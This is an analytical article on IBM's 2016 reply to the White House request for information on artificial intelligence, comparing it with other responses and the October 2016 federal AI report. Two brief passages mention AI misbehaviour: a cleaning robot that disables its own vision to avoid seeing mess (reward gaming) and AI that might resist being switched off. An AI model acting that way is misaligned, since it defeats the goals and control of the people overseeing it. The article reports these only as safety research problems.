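# IBM's 2016 response to the White House request for information on artificial intelligence

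## The White House request and how IBM answered it

In June 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public how the United States should prepare for artificial intelligence (AI). It received 161 replies, including an essay of about 2,000 words that IBM sent that summer. IBM preferred to read "AI" as "augmented intelligence", meaning systems that extend human expertise instead of replicating human intelligence. The company recommended that federal policy focus mainly on IBM's own approach, which it called cognitive computing, and it thought that people often overstated the risks of AI.

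The filing has since gained a reputation as an argument against AI-specific regulation (rules that apply because a product uses AI) and as an influence on *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the National Science and Technology Council report that the White House published in October 2016. Whether either reputation is deserved depends on what IBM filed, which is surprisingly hard to establish for a public comment from so large a company.

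### Workshops, a subcommittee and a public notice

OSTP's work on AI became public on 3 May 2016, when Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer, announced a series of workshops and an interagency working group. In *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, Darrow (2016) took the workshops as a sign that AI had become a prominent topic. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a post with the same title as the later report, Felten listed jobs, safety and regulation among the policy problems and warned that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways".

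The working group was a new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence under the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, from the Social Security Administration to the Central Intelligence Agency, along with seven offices of the president's staff. The group was to track the state of the art in government, industry and other countries, and to coordinate how federal agencies responded. Felten co-chaired the group with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at OSTP, was its executive secretary.

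Lyons was also the designated recipient for public comments sent by fax or mail, and this subcommittee later wrote the October report. IBM's reply therefore went to people who worked very close to the drafting. It could have influenced the report, but this connection is not evidence that it did.

Sources differ on the number of workshops. The Kurzweil Library's *White House to study benefits and risks of AI* (2016) listed four planned events: law and governance in Seattle on 24 May, AI for social good in Washington on 7 June, safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June, and social and economic effects in New York on 7 July. Wright's *White House OSTP Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for one of the co-hosts on the day of the Pittsburgh meeting, still described New York as the fourth and final workshop. By October the National Science and Technology Council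 counted five, adding a session at Stanford University on 23 June. More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person.

OSTP published its request for information (RFI) in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, on 27 June, after three of the five workshops had ended. The *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appears on pages 41610 and 41611 of that year's volume.

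In a request for information (RFI), an agency publishes questions, anyone may answer, and the agency may do what it likes with the answers. A regulator that proposes a rule normally has to publish the proposal and respond to significant objections before the rule takes effect, but an RFI contains no proposal and binds nobody. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which issued this one, had a role limited to advising and coordinating. Respondents could hope at most to influence a later report or officials' thinking, and OSTP did not promise even that. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) states that the workshops and the subcommittee's efforts "may feed into the development of a public report", but that sentence does not mention the written comments.

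OSTP listed eleven topics. The first four were the subjects of the original workshops: legal and governance implications, AI for public good, safety and control, and social and economic implications. The next five concerned research and training. OSTP asked about the most fundamental questions in AI research, the most important gaps, and the training that would be needed, including how universities could keep their faculty as enrolment in AI courses grew rapidly. It also asked how to encourage multidisciplinary research and which data sets would speed up development. The tenth topic was "market shaping", which includes incentive prizes and advance market commitments, where a buyer promises to pay for a product that does not yet exist. The eleventh was anything else OSTP should consider.

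The notice does not contain the word "regulation", although Felten had used it in May. A respondent who wanted to argue about rules had to raise the subject, most naturally under "legal and governance implications". There was no proposed AI law or rule for IBM or anyone else to oppose.

Replies were due by 22 July, 25 days after publication. OSTP would not consider replies longer than 2,000 words or pay for them, and it asked respondents to give the number of each question they answered. It also warned that it might post replies online unchanged. Felten and Lyons (2016) announced the release of all 161 responses on 6 September and thanked individuals, academics, non-profit organizations and companies.

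The 161 figure counts submissions rather than people. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's compilation, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), includes one student's comment twice, word for word, as Respondents 12 and 13, and entries 5, 6 and 7 all come from one contributor. Some entries are full policy papers, while Respondent 8 wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", probably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

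### A respondent with something to sell

IBM had a commercial stake in the US government's view of AI. In 2011 its question-answering system Watson beat two former champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM then used the Watson name to sell AI products to businesses. By early 2016 it was investing heavily in this business. Fortune reported in February that IBM was paying $2.6 billion for Truven Health, a health-data company.

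In the same month, IBM put the Watson name on a $5 million prize for teams that could show people and "cognitive technologies" working together on large social problems, according to R&D World's *$5 Million AI Competition launched by X Prize and IBM* (2016). The teams were to compete for interim prizes each year at IBM's World of Watson conference. IBM was therefore already running an incentive prize when OSTP asked, in its tenth topic, what such prizes could do for AI.

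IBM avoided the term "artificial intelligence" where it could and wrote of "cognitive" systems, meaning tools that help people draw insight from large amounts of unstructured data such as text and images. IBM's *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing* announced a "Cognitive Era" and proposed to judge the technology by its practical results, listing return on investment first and also including curing diseases, instead of by its ability to imitate people. *Learning to trust AI systems* explained that IBM saw "little commercial or societal imperative" for creating artificial intelligence as such, and that "cognitive computing" and "augmented intelligence" described its work better.

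IBM's commercial interest does not make its advice wrong. Many people with nothing to sell have also thought that computers should assist experts and not replace them. But "cognitive computing" was both a view about how people and machines should divide their work and the label on IBM's products, so OSTP could not easily adopt the view without advertising the products. The essay's closing summary, which the North Carolina technology news site WRAL TechWire reprinted at length, shows this difficulty. Between its recommendations to policymakers and its final plea for cognitive computing, it has about 85 words on IBM's approach to "bringing AI systems to market".

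Guruduth Banavar, who led cognitive computing research at IBM, signed the reply. Jim Spohrer, a colleague who had long worked on IBM's relations with universities, presented it in public. Their roles don't show who wrote it. Banavar's note to OSTP lists him as the contact but names no author for the essay, and WRAL TechWire credited only "IBM researchers".

### The cover note and the essay behind it

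OSTP's compilation, dated 1 September 2016, lists IBM as Respondent 146. IBM's entry is a few lines long, while Google's, immediately before it, runs to several pages. The IBM entry is a note from Banavar telling OSTP that the response was "a 2000 word essay" at an address on IBM's research website. He pointed out that each section ended with links to further information, and offered a PDF to anyone who wanted one. The compilation includes none of the essay.

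This was an odd way to answer. OSTP had set a limit of 2,000 words, and the links let IBM show officials more material while keeping the essay within that limit. Linking also meant that IBM, not the government, held the text and could revise it or take it down after the deadline.

IBM may well have revised the essay after the closing date of 22 July. *IBM briefs the White House about artificial intelligence* (2016), a reader's blog post of 12 August, discusses the essay's sections on social and economic implications and on education, and labels each "Version from: July 28, 2016". IBM's note to OSTP is undated, but the next entry, from a law professor at George Mason University, is dated 22 July. If OSTP numbered the replies in the order they arrived, IBM's came on or close to the last day.

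Most likely, Banavar sent the note in time and IBM edited or republished the linked pages on 28 July, before announcing the essay to the public on 3 August. The blogger might instead have recorded the date wrongly, or copied a date stamp that the website updated automatically. Given the 28 July date, the wording journalists quoted in August may differ from the wording at that address on 22 July, though any changes may have been trivial.

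The essay's page on IBM's website no longer opens, so readers have to piece the text together from excerpts. The longest excerpt is the closing summary, published in WRAL TechWire. It runs to roughly 475 words, a little under a quarter of the essay's stated length, and includes IBM's four recommendations to policymakers, the sentence about overstated risks and the plea for cognitive computing. IBM's conclusions therefore survive in its own words, but the record of the reasoning behind them is much less complete.

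PYMNTS's *IBM Schools White House On AI* quotes three passages from IBM's response: the opening on the growth of digital information, a forecast about jobs and living standards, and a paragraph on trust. FedScoop's *Experts*, a news report on several of the responses, also quotes some sentences on ethics and on what IBM hoped AI would do for "critical systems". It only paraphrases the education section, saying that government could work with universities and other partners to make AI training more accessible.

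*Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Banavar, 2016), the blog post of 3 August, is a rewrite of the essay that covers the same ground under the same signature. It is good evidence of what IBM wanted to stress, but poor evidence of the essay's wording. In the essay, as PYMNTS quoted it, the world's growing store of data held "the secrets to defeating cancer", while in the post it held "much needed clues" that professionals could use. The passage on trust is nearly identical in both, including the comparison with a cash machine that registers a deposit.

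The section headings also survive in Futurism's *IBM Made a 'Crash Course' For The White House*, which printed all ten. They cover all eleven of OSTP's topics, with the two questions about research merged into one section. IBM changed the order, opening with AI for public good, the economy and education. It moved law and governance from first to ninth, and safety and control from third to eighth. The benefits therefore came in the first half of the essay and both of these sections in the second, though the order may not mean much.

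The missing text makes it hard to tell where IBM stood on regulation. None of these accounts places a quotation under the heading "Legal and governance implications of AI", the first place to look. The journalists do not say which section their quotations came from, so matching the surviving sentences to the headings is partly guesswork.

### Reception in August 2016

The press liked the essay, mainly as an explanation. TechCrunch, a technology news site, called it a "101" class on AI, according to PYMNTS, and told readers that anyone who finished it would probably be the best-informed person in the room. PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, agreed and recommended reading the whole thing. Futurism also called it an "AI 101" and, like PYMNTS, relied on TechCrunch's judgement, so this is closer to one favourable review than to three. PYMNTS and Futurism both remarked on the essay's length.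 PYMNTS called it "voluminous", though it is only 2,000 words long, so its writer may have been counting the linked pages.

This praise was for clear writing about a technical subject, and it doesn't show whether IBM's policy advice was good. FedScoop, which reports on technology in the federal government, came closer to treating the essay as one position among several. It contrasted IBM's optimism about jobs with warnings from speakers at a White House event that automation could put many lower- and middle-class workers out of work. IBM's terminology seems to be the part of its response that lasted. *Augmented intelligence vs. artificial intelligence*, a look back at the RFI from the W. P. Carey School of Business in February 2017, cited IBM for its emphasis on augmented intelligence.

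The blogger who had noted the July dates disagreed with IBM most directly, accepting most of its response but not its assurance that everyone gains when productivity rises. In the 1980s, a German popular science magazine had predicted that by the new millennium robots would let people earn a good living on about four hours' work a day. According to the blogger, productivity rose roughly as forecast, but only a fraction of society in the industrialized West benefited.

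## What IBM's essay argued

In August 2016 a blogger copied out the essay, IBM (2016), apparently in full, with its introduction, ten lettered sections and closing recommendations. Apart from trivial differences, the wording matches the passages that PYMNTS and FedScoop quoted.

The copy runs to about 1,900 words, close to OSTP's limit of 2,000. Its concluding remarks stop after the four recommendations, at a link marked "See more". WRAL TechWire printed a longer version of these remarks, which begins with the same words and continues for well over 300 more, enough to have put the essay over the limit. The extra text includes the request to make cognitive computing the "main thrust to AI policy" and the claim that the risks are "often overstated". The news site most likely copied the page behind the link. IBM's cover note pointed OSTP to the linked pages, so the longer remarks are still IBM's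 stated position, but an official who read only the essay would not have seen them.

### From artificial to augmented intelligence

IBM opened by saying it preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", which it associated with attempts to "replicate all of human intelligence". About 160 words after naming the research field, it named its own product, describing cognitive computing as "what we bring to market today in the form of IBM Watson".

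IBM defined cognitive computing as a set of capabilities based on machine learning, reasoning, language, speech, vision, human interfaces, high-performance computing and new kinds of hardware. That definition covers nearly every AI technique of 2016, so cognitive computing must differ from the rest of AI in its purpose, which is to help a person decide instead of deciding for them.

A policymaker who accepted this framing would treat AI as a tool under a person's control, and would hold mainly that person or their employer responsible when something went wrong. They would expect most systems to be built for one task in one industry, where a health or banking regulator may already have authority. They would treat systems that have broad abilities, or that act without anyone approving each step, as exceptions that policy could address later. The government would also be planning research and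 training around a category that one company had named and was selling.

IBM did not explain any of this, and it's hard to say what "main thrust" would have meant in practice. The four recommendations do not mention cognitive computing.

There is still a good case for the framing. Most AI systems of the time did one narrow job, and a hospital buying one needed to know how to divide work between doctors and software, which a debate about machine minds would not have settled. Engineers also routinely combined the work of people and computers. The W. P. Carey School of Business article describes "human computation problems", such as reading messy images or characters, in which designers give crowds of people the parts that require common sense. IBM made human control more explicit in *Augmented Intelligence Requires Human Direction* (2017), a sponsored article on the news site Defense One. The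 article claimed that people and machines can be more effective together than either is alone.

Some readers saw the phrase "augmented intelligence" as marketing. ArnoldIT's *Has IBM Channeled Palantir with Augmented Intelligence?* (2016), a blog post published two weeks after IBM's announcement, pointed out that the data-analysis company Palantir already used the phrase to make clear that its software needed trained staff. The blogger liked that message and objected mainly to IBM telling everyone what AI "should" stand for. In 2019 Carole Irgang, an executive at IBM's consultancy IBM iX, told a marketing conference, "I'd like to rebrand 'artificial intelligence' as 'augmented intelligence'", according to the marketing publication WARC. Her remark came three years later, so it does not show what Banavar had in mind in 2016, and the phrase could be accurate even if IBM also used it as a slogan.

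A more serious objection is that the framing leaves out systems that act on their own. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the long-term effects of AI, raised this possibility in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's compilation. It expected AI to serve as a tool in the short term, but thought systems might later become "agents that accomplish goals furnished to them by humans". Even if IBM declined to build such agents, other companies could, and a policy designed for tools would do little to address them.

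In the longer closing remarks, IBM itself also looked beyond tools, predicting a gradual progression "from cognitive tool to assistant to collaborator to coach to mediator". It gave no dates and did not define the stages, saying only that cognitive systems were still very hard to build. A coach perhaps still extends someone's expertise, but a mediator stands between people who want different things, and it is much less clear whose expertise it would extend or who would direct it.

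### Public good, jobs and education

The section on public good covers eight areas: healthcare, social services, education, financial services, transportation, public safety, the environment and infrastructure. It goes into the most detail on healthcare, where a system would take in a patient's records and the medical literature, find similar patients, compare the available treatments, rank them by relevance, risk and preference, and recommend the most effective. IBM introduces the list with "We are already doing much of this work", but every item describes what AI systems "can" do, and none mentions a specific project, customer or result.

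Two of the examples show a gap in the idea of augmentation. IBM suggested that AI could widen access to finance by "qualifying applicants" and could help build "predictive models for crime". The system helps the lender or the police analyst, but the consequences fall on the applicant or on people in the neighbourhood that the model flags. Asking only whether the system makes its user better at the job leaves out its effects on these people. IBM did mention bias later in the essay, as a problem with training data.

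IBM expected AI to create new companies, jobs and markets because, it argued, new technologies like AI had historically led to higher productivity, higher earnings and overall job growth. The essay cites no study, period or industry in support. In the longer closing remarks, IBM added that AI "may displace jobs to other activities" but "does not replace them". It presumably meant that people whose tasks disappear will find other work, so total employment will hold up. But even if total employment rises, there can be a great deal of hardship, since the people who lose jobs may not be the ones who get the new ones.

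IBM offered better evidence that September. In *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, Banavar quoted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, as finding that new technologies had historically created more work through rising incomes than they had displaced. Banavar also referred to "study after study" without naming any. The OECD's finding about the past applies to AI only if AI, like earlier machines, leaves people enough work that they can still do better or more cheaply. IBM did not argue that it would, though this was the point in dispute.

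The history is also less comforting than the essay suggests. Banavar acknowledges in his paper that the Industrial Revolution brought "major upheaval in labor markets", which the essay leaves out. Respondent 116 in OSTP's compilation drew a warning from the same period, because decades passed before wages rose across the board and governments took nearly a century to respond with new education and welfare systems. Even if IBM is right about the long run, its argument offers very little to someone who was 45 in 2016.

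In the same section, IBM wrote that AI systems would need "significant social capabilities" before society fully accepted them, because they affect people's emotions and decisions. It gave care of the elderly as an example. The systems would also have to learn and follow principles of behaviour that align them with human values.

IBM complained that most AI courses and platforms required programming and advanced mathematics. It wanted government agencies, universities, research institutions and foundations to open the subject to more students and to professionals changing careers. The blog post *IBM briefs the White House about artificial intelligence* argued that AI that teaches was the bigger opportunity, and cited "Jill Watson", an AI teaching assistant at Georgia Tech whose students didn't realize for a semester that it was software.

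### Research gaps, data and prizes

IBM was most concrete about research. It listed five areas where the field needed advances:

- Machine learning and reasoning. Most systems learned from huge numbers of examples that people had labelled. IBM wanted systems that could learn as humans do, through instruction, discussion and practice, and that could generalize from very little data and carry skills from one task to another.
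- Decision techniques, for modelling systemic risks, weighing trade-offs, spotting anomalies in context, protecting privacy during analysis and choosing under uncertainty.
- Systems with deep knowledge of a professional field such as medicine, engineering or law. These would "ultimately" have to manage contradictions, design experiments and negotiate.
- Data assurance and trust. Data can be biased, incomplete or deliberately corrupted, so researchers needed ways to validate it. IBM thought people would trust systems that know their users' intentions, explain their reasoning, learn from mistakes and "can be independently certified".
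- Far more efficient computing, including cloud systems, quantum devices, new types of memory, chips modelled on the brain, and approximate computing, which gives up some precision to save time or energy.

A system that learns as humans do, transfers its skills and negotiates is more general than a tool for a "well-defined" task. IBM did not strictly contradict itself, because it had said only that it was not trying to replicate *all* of human intelligence, but success in this programme would bring AI closer to that.

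IBM described the lack of public access to large, well-curated training data as a major bottleneck. It said that each new ability, such as understanding video, needed a new data set, and that specialized data for tasks like cancer radiology or insurance adjustment were often hard to get. IBM called for incentives to share both data and trained models, such as through "model zoos", which are public collections of reusable models. It did not say who should provide the incentives. It also did not offer any data of its own, although it was buying a health-data company that year.

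On multidisciplinary research, IBM argued that AI researchers could not fill most of the gaps alone and would need help from fields such as law, psychology, philosophy, sociology and art, as well as from professional associations. IBM was setting up a network of academic centres for this purpose.

On prizes, IBM cited its own Watson AI XPRIZE, which it had announced in February. According to Fortune's *IBM to hold $5 million Watson artificial intelligence contest* (2016), the interim prizes would total $500,000 and the winner in 2020 would receive the other $4.5 million. The organizers set no particular problem, and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, said teams would "effectively call their own shots". The three finalists were to give talks at the TED conference, where the audience would choose the winner, according to IBM's *Watson A.I. XPRIZE, a Cognitive Computing Challenge*.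 Teams did not have to rely on Watson, and XPRIZE's *Frequently Asked Questions* said IBM hoped they would use many other technologies.

IBM's answer to OSTP's question about market-shaping was weak. A prize with a fixed target lets everyone see whether a team has hit it. When each team picks its own problem and an audience votes at the end, the organizers learn less about the state of the technology, and good speakers have an advantage. IBM also did not discuss advance market commitments, the other mechanism OSTP had named, or say what the government itself should do.

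### Safety as a matter of trust

IBM answered OSTP's question about safety and control by arguing that people would come to trust AI through experience, as they had learned to trust a cash machine to register a deposit or a car to stop when they brake. IBM wrote, "Put simply, we trust things that behave as we expect them to." It offered no evidence beyond these two comparisons.

IBM's comparisons to cash machines and brakes work best for AI systems whose results the user can see. A depositor can check the balance, and a driver feels the car slow down. A patient who follows an AI system's treatment recommendation never finds out how the alternative would have gone, so even long experience might teach the patient little about how good the system is. Experience is also only part of why Americans trust cash machines and brakes. Federal rules set braking standards for new cars and give bank customers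 a way to dispute cash machine errors.

IBM said trust would require both experience and "a system of best practices" covering social norms and values, algorithmic accountability, compliance with existing legislation and policy, and privacy protection. IBM was developing this system with partners, university researchers and competitors, which left most of the drafting to industry.

The section does not discuss control, including how an operator would notice that a system was failing or how anyone would stop it. IBM also did not support its broader claims about risk. It wrote in the essay that the benefits of AI "far outweigh its risks", and added in the longer closing remarks that the risks could "in any case be managed and mitigated". It did not say which risks people were overstating or who was overstating them.

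### What IBM said about regulation

The essay does not argue against AI-specific regulation. Its section on legal and governance implications is about 90 words long. In it, IBM called responsibility "the foundation for AI policymaking", recommended inclusive dialogues that go "beyond the headlines and hype", compared AI with the steam engine and the microprocessor, and described a shared duty to develop AI "the right way and for the right reasons". The section does not discuss liability, name an agency or propose a rule. The next section, on business models, is a single sentence about rewarding better outcomes.

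IBM mentioned regulation elsewhere in the essay, but only in passing. It listed regulation among the kinds of expertise that AI research would need and suggested that AI could help financial firms comply with federal, state and local regulations. The remark about independent certification is the closest IBM came to asking for an outside check. It appears among the research gaps, and IBM did not say who would certify what.

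The essay closes with four recommendations for policymakers: supporting a fact-based dialogue about what AI can and cannot do, developing "progressive" social and economic policies for using AI for the public good, developing education and workforce programmes, and investing in long-range interdisciplinary research. In these recommendations, IBM neither proposed a regulator or new safety rules nor asked the government to refrain from introducing them. In the blog post announcing the response, Banavar called governments "important partners in achieving the full potential of AI", a description that does not specify what they should do.

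IBM's essay did not ask for rules, but it did not argue against them either. The next entry in OSTP's compilation, by the law professor James Cooper, did oppose them. Cooper argued that policymakers should act on actual or likely harms, that rules set in advance adapt poorly to a changing technology, and that competition often corrects biased decisions faster than government can. IBM gave OSTP no such reasons to weigh, and there are several possible explanations. It may have thought existing law was enough, which would fit its phrase about "existing legislation and policy", though it never said so. It may have preferred not to raise a subject that OSTP's notice had not mentioned by name. Or it may have said more on the page linked from the legal section.

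IBM's essay did not argue against regulation, though following its advice could have had a similar result in practice. A government that did only what IBM recommended would have paid for research and training, hosted a dialogue and left the rules as they were, which would have satisfied some opponents of regulation.

### Banavar's paper on trust

In September 2016, after the deadline for replies, IBM published Banavar's paper, which repeats the essay's two paragraphs on trust almost word for word and builds on them. One of the few changes is an improvement, because the essay refers only to earning trust, while the paper's phrase "the right level of trust" allows that people might trust a system too much.

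The paper also gives practical detail that the essay lacks. Banavar wanted companies to have an ethics adviser assess each product, to test for ethical problems in the field before wide release, and to collect user feedback afterwards. He also wanted every AI system to come with a companion system that explains its recommendations in understandable terms. He proposed teaching systems values by combining fixed rules, which are easy to control but rigid, with learning from human behaviour, which is flexible but can teach the wrong values. Each system would store the resulting values in an "ethics module", starting with the professional codes of fields such as medicine and finance. Banavar said testing had to continue after release, under human supervision, because systems might behave unexpectedly once they combined data from separate sources. IBM had also set up an internal Cognitive Ethics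 Board.

Banavar gave regulators a role that they do not have in the essay. Requirements such as the US health-privacy law HIPAA and the Basel III banking standards already defined what explanation systems in those industries had to cover. Banavar called making sure that companies followed ethical guidelines a "collective responsibility" of AI developers, the industries using AI and "the regulatory agencies that oversee safe and fair business practices". Banavar did not propose a new agency for AI.

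Banavar ends the paper by saying that the risks of AI are manageable and that the "far greater risk" would be to "stifle or otherwise ..." its development. This is the closest the paper comes to the position people attribute to it. Banavar may have meant the sentence as a warning against regulation, as a reader could easily assume, but he does not specify who might stifle AI. Earlier in the paper, he warns that "myth and misunderstanding" could push AI off course, so he may have been thinking of public fear as much as of law.

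## Other responses and the October 2016 report

Several groups that replied to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) openly took the position on regulation that people later attributed to IBM. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued in OSTP's compilation of responses that regulators "should stand down for the time being" and step in only once a harm became realistic enough to justify it. It feared that talk of doomsday would lead to rules whose costs nobody had weighed.

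Engine, which represents start-ups, also wanted light regulation. It was particularly concerned about the Department of Transportation's recent hint that self-driving technology might need approval before it reached the road. Engine argued that many AI systems improve through use, so restricting their release could also delay safety improvements. That may well be true, but other road users bear the risk while a self-driving system is improving.

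### The case for existing law

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) made the most careful argument for relying on existing law. US discrimination law already covers statistical decisions in lending, insurance, housing and employment. If a hiring practice disproportionately harms a protected group, the employer must show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the practice is illegal if an alternative would meet the employer's needs without the unequal effect. Because this test is based on outcomes, it applies equally whether the employer uses a clerk's checklist or a neural network.

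SIIA illustrated the test with a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study of the credit-based scores that car insurers use. The scores predicted risk, and protected groups had lower scores and paid more. But the scores were not merely proxies for group membership, and the commission found no other model that predicted as well with less effect on those groups. SIIA concluded that the scores would probably pass the test, but acknowledged that many people still thought them unfair and that some states had banned them.

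The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because nobody could know whether the scores passed until somebody carried out that study. SIIA thought a general duty to audit statistical models would be too broad, but it admitted that discrimination law covers only some industries. Without audits, people may have no way of finding out that a system treats them unfairly.

Google asked OSTP for a cautious approach led by expert agencies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted the government to bring existing agencies together before considering new rules, and the Application Developers Alliance took a similar position.

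Microsoft put more emphasis on shared principles, including that AI should assist humanity, be transparent and guard against bias. It also called for research into best practices, such as introducing new capabilities in safety-critical fields through phases of study, testing and reporting, like clinical trials for new drugs. Microsoft did not say that these phases should be compulsory, but it gave officials far more detail than IBM did with its "system of best practices".

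The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, warned that accidents with sufficiently advanced AI could seriously endanger society. But it called regulation on those grounds "extremely premature and undesirable", because the systems of 2016 were not nearly powerful enough to pose that danger. It asked for federal funding for safety research instead, including work on AI that would have no incentive to resist being switched off.

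### Respondents who wanted more from the law

Frank Pasquale, a law professor, wanted the law to steer AI towards complementing workers. IBM hoped for much the same result, but it presented augmentation as something the systems it was selling already did. IBM's choice of product could not bring about that result on its own, because an employer who can save money by replacing staff may prefer a different supplier, a problem that Pasquale's proposal at least addressed.

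The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 organizations, was concerned with systems that decide who gets a job interview or whom the police stop. It noted that companies using AI in recruitment had hired more people without degrees, but warned that a system that ignores existing disparities can easily reinforce them. It said that independent review might be necessary. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, also raised the problem of bias.

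Two other responses in OSTP's compilation called for more outside oversight of AI than IBM did. The American College of Radiology wanted safety standards for AI in medical imaging that regulators and professional associations could enforce together, partly by certifying algorithms. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted the law to require disclosure of the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He feared that companies would use AI to influence hundreds of millions of people at once, and suggested that inspectors could find hidden systems by their use of energy, chips and network capacity.

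### How the October report approached regulation

The National Science and Technology Council reported a "general consensus" among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. The commenters wanted agencies to adapt existing rules where necessary.

This is a fair account of the companies, trade groups and think tanks. It also mostly fits the radiologists and the civil rights coalition, since they asked for oversight of particular uses. It does not fit Hibbard, whose disclosure rule would have covered all advanced AI. The council gave no count of opinions, and its footnote cites only the blog post in which Felten and Lyons released the responses. IBM's essay took no position on the question, so it did not visibly contribute to the consensus.

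The council's own approach started with the product. A regulator should consider the risks that AI removes from a car or an aircraft as well as those it adds. If existing rules already cover a risk, the regulator should first ask whether those rules are adequate or need adapting. If a new requirement would raise costs or slow useful innovation, officials should look for a cheaper version that protects safety and fair competition equally well.

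Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) reported to robotics researchers that the White House was not pushing for broad regulation and had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators. This is correct, but the council did support new rules for particular products. It described a federal rule, in force since August, that allowed widespread commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, but only in daylight, at up to 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator. Regulators planned to relax these limits as evidence of safety accumulated.

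The Department of Transportation had issued guidance on automated vehicles in September, with a 15-point safety assessment, and had discussed new powers it might seek. The council recommended that the department keep developing its framework for fully automated vehicles. Such rules apply because a machine does the driving, so the October report endorsed a limited form of AI-specific regulation. The report also recommended that agencies bring in senior technical experts when setting such policy.

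### Research, fairness and safety

Most of the report's 23 recommendations concern how federal agencies should fund, use or monitor AI. The council wanted the government to prioritize basic and long-term research, which private firms underfund because the firm that pays for it shares the benefits with everyone. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015. The council also wanted agencies to release more data for training AI, and it proposed a study of how to enlarge and diversify the AI workforce. It recommended that schools and universities include ethics, security, privacy and safety in their AI courses.

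The council explained bias better than IBM, which had treated it as a fault in the data. It borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which an online service trains a model to spot false names. People who invent names often choose unusual ones, so the model learns to treat any first name that occurs only once as suspect. A small ethnic group with its own naming traditions will have more such names, and the model will wrongly reject more of its members. This happens even if the data represent the whole population accurately, so correcting the data would not solve the problem.

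The council's recommendations were narrower than its analysis. It asked federal agencies to test systems that help make important decisions about individuals, and to ensure that state and local programmes buying such systems with federal grants could show that the systems were fair and effective. It made no similar recommendation for private employers or lenders.

The council also asked for more on safety than IBM did. IBM expected people to come to trust AI through experience, but the council said a system "cannot and should not be deployed" until its makers have justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. It quoted a list of practical problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research paper. In one, a cleaning robot that earns rewards for a tidy room disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. The council wanted AI researchers and safety engineers to develop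 methods as mature as those for aircraft and bridges.

### General AI and jobs

IBM's essay set aside the idea of replicating all of human intelligence, but the council discussed it under the name "General AI", meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The council thought such a system was at least decades away, though it also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers considered one at least 50 per cent likely by 2040.

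The council concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things whether or not those fears are justified. In either case, it should address present risks to security, privacy and safety while funding research on the longer term. This argument holds only if measures against today's risks also prepare the government for later ones, which the council asserted with little support.

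The report still recommended that the government watch for milestones in AI at home and abroad, and that companies tell it when they expected to reach one. When officials asked researchers what might signal the approach of general AI, the specific technical challenge they cited most often was transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned in one task to another. IBM had listed the same ability among its research gaps, as a way to improve its tools. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the long-term safety of AI, welcomed the report's attention to general AI.

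The council was also less confident than IBM about jobs. It expected AI to raise productivity but warned that AI could eliminate low- and medium-skill jobs or push down their wages. It thought the government would probably have to intervene to share the benefits. It called for a further study by the end of the year, and the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) in December.

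### Testing IBM's influence

The table below compares IBM's main requests with the closest passages in the October report and gives examples of other respondents who made similar requests.

| IBM's request | Closest match in the October report | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive computing as the "main thrust" of policy | None | Microsoft and DeepMind favoured augmentation, but not under IBM's name for it |
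| A fact-based dialogue about AI | No numbered recommendation, but the conclusion says government should convene conversations | Microsoft, Niskanen Center |
| "Progressive" social and economic policies | Recommendations 1 (AI for public benefit) and 15 (study of jobs) | SIIA, Respondent 116 |
| Education and workforce programmes | Recommendations 14 (workforce study) and 18 (ethics in courses) | DeepMind, XPRIZE Foundation |
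| Long-range interdisciplinary research | Recommendation 13 (basic and long-term research) | Microsoft, XPRIZE Foundation |
| Incentives to share data and trained models | Recommendation 2 (open data), with nothing on trained models | US Chamber of Commerce, NVIDIA |
| Best practices for trust, and independent certification | Recommendations 16 (testing by agencies) and 19 (safety engineering), with nothing on independent certification | Microsoft, American College of Radiology |

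Everything IBM wanted except cognitive computing has at least a loose match in the October 2016 report, but other respondents wanted these things too and were sometimes closer to the final wording. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the federal government to release good data sets, which is closer to Recommendation 2 than IBM's request for incentives. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, wanted compulsory ethics courses in computer science degrees, which is closer to Recommendation 18 than anything in IBM's essay.

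A match between IBM's response and the report is evidence of IBM's influence only if it would have been less likely without IBM. Throughout the workshops, officials had heard business leaders, technologists and economists call for more research money, and the White House's own economists supported the idea. Recommendation 13 would very probably have appeared even if IBM had never replied, so it is very weak evidence of IBM's influence. It is also weak evidence that any other single respondent who asked for research money had an influence, though together they may have made a difference.

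The respondents and the council were also answering the same questions. OSTP had already asked about data sets, training and research gaps, so both IBM and the council were bound to discuss them.

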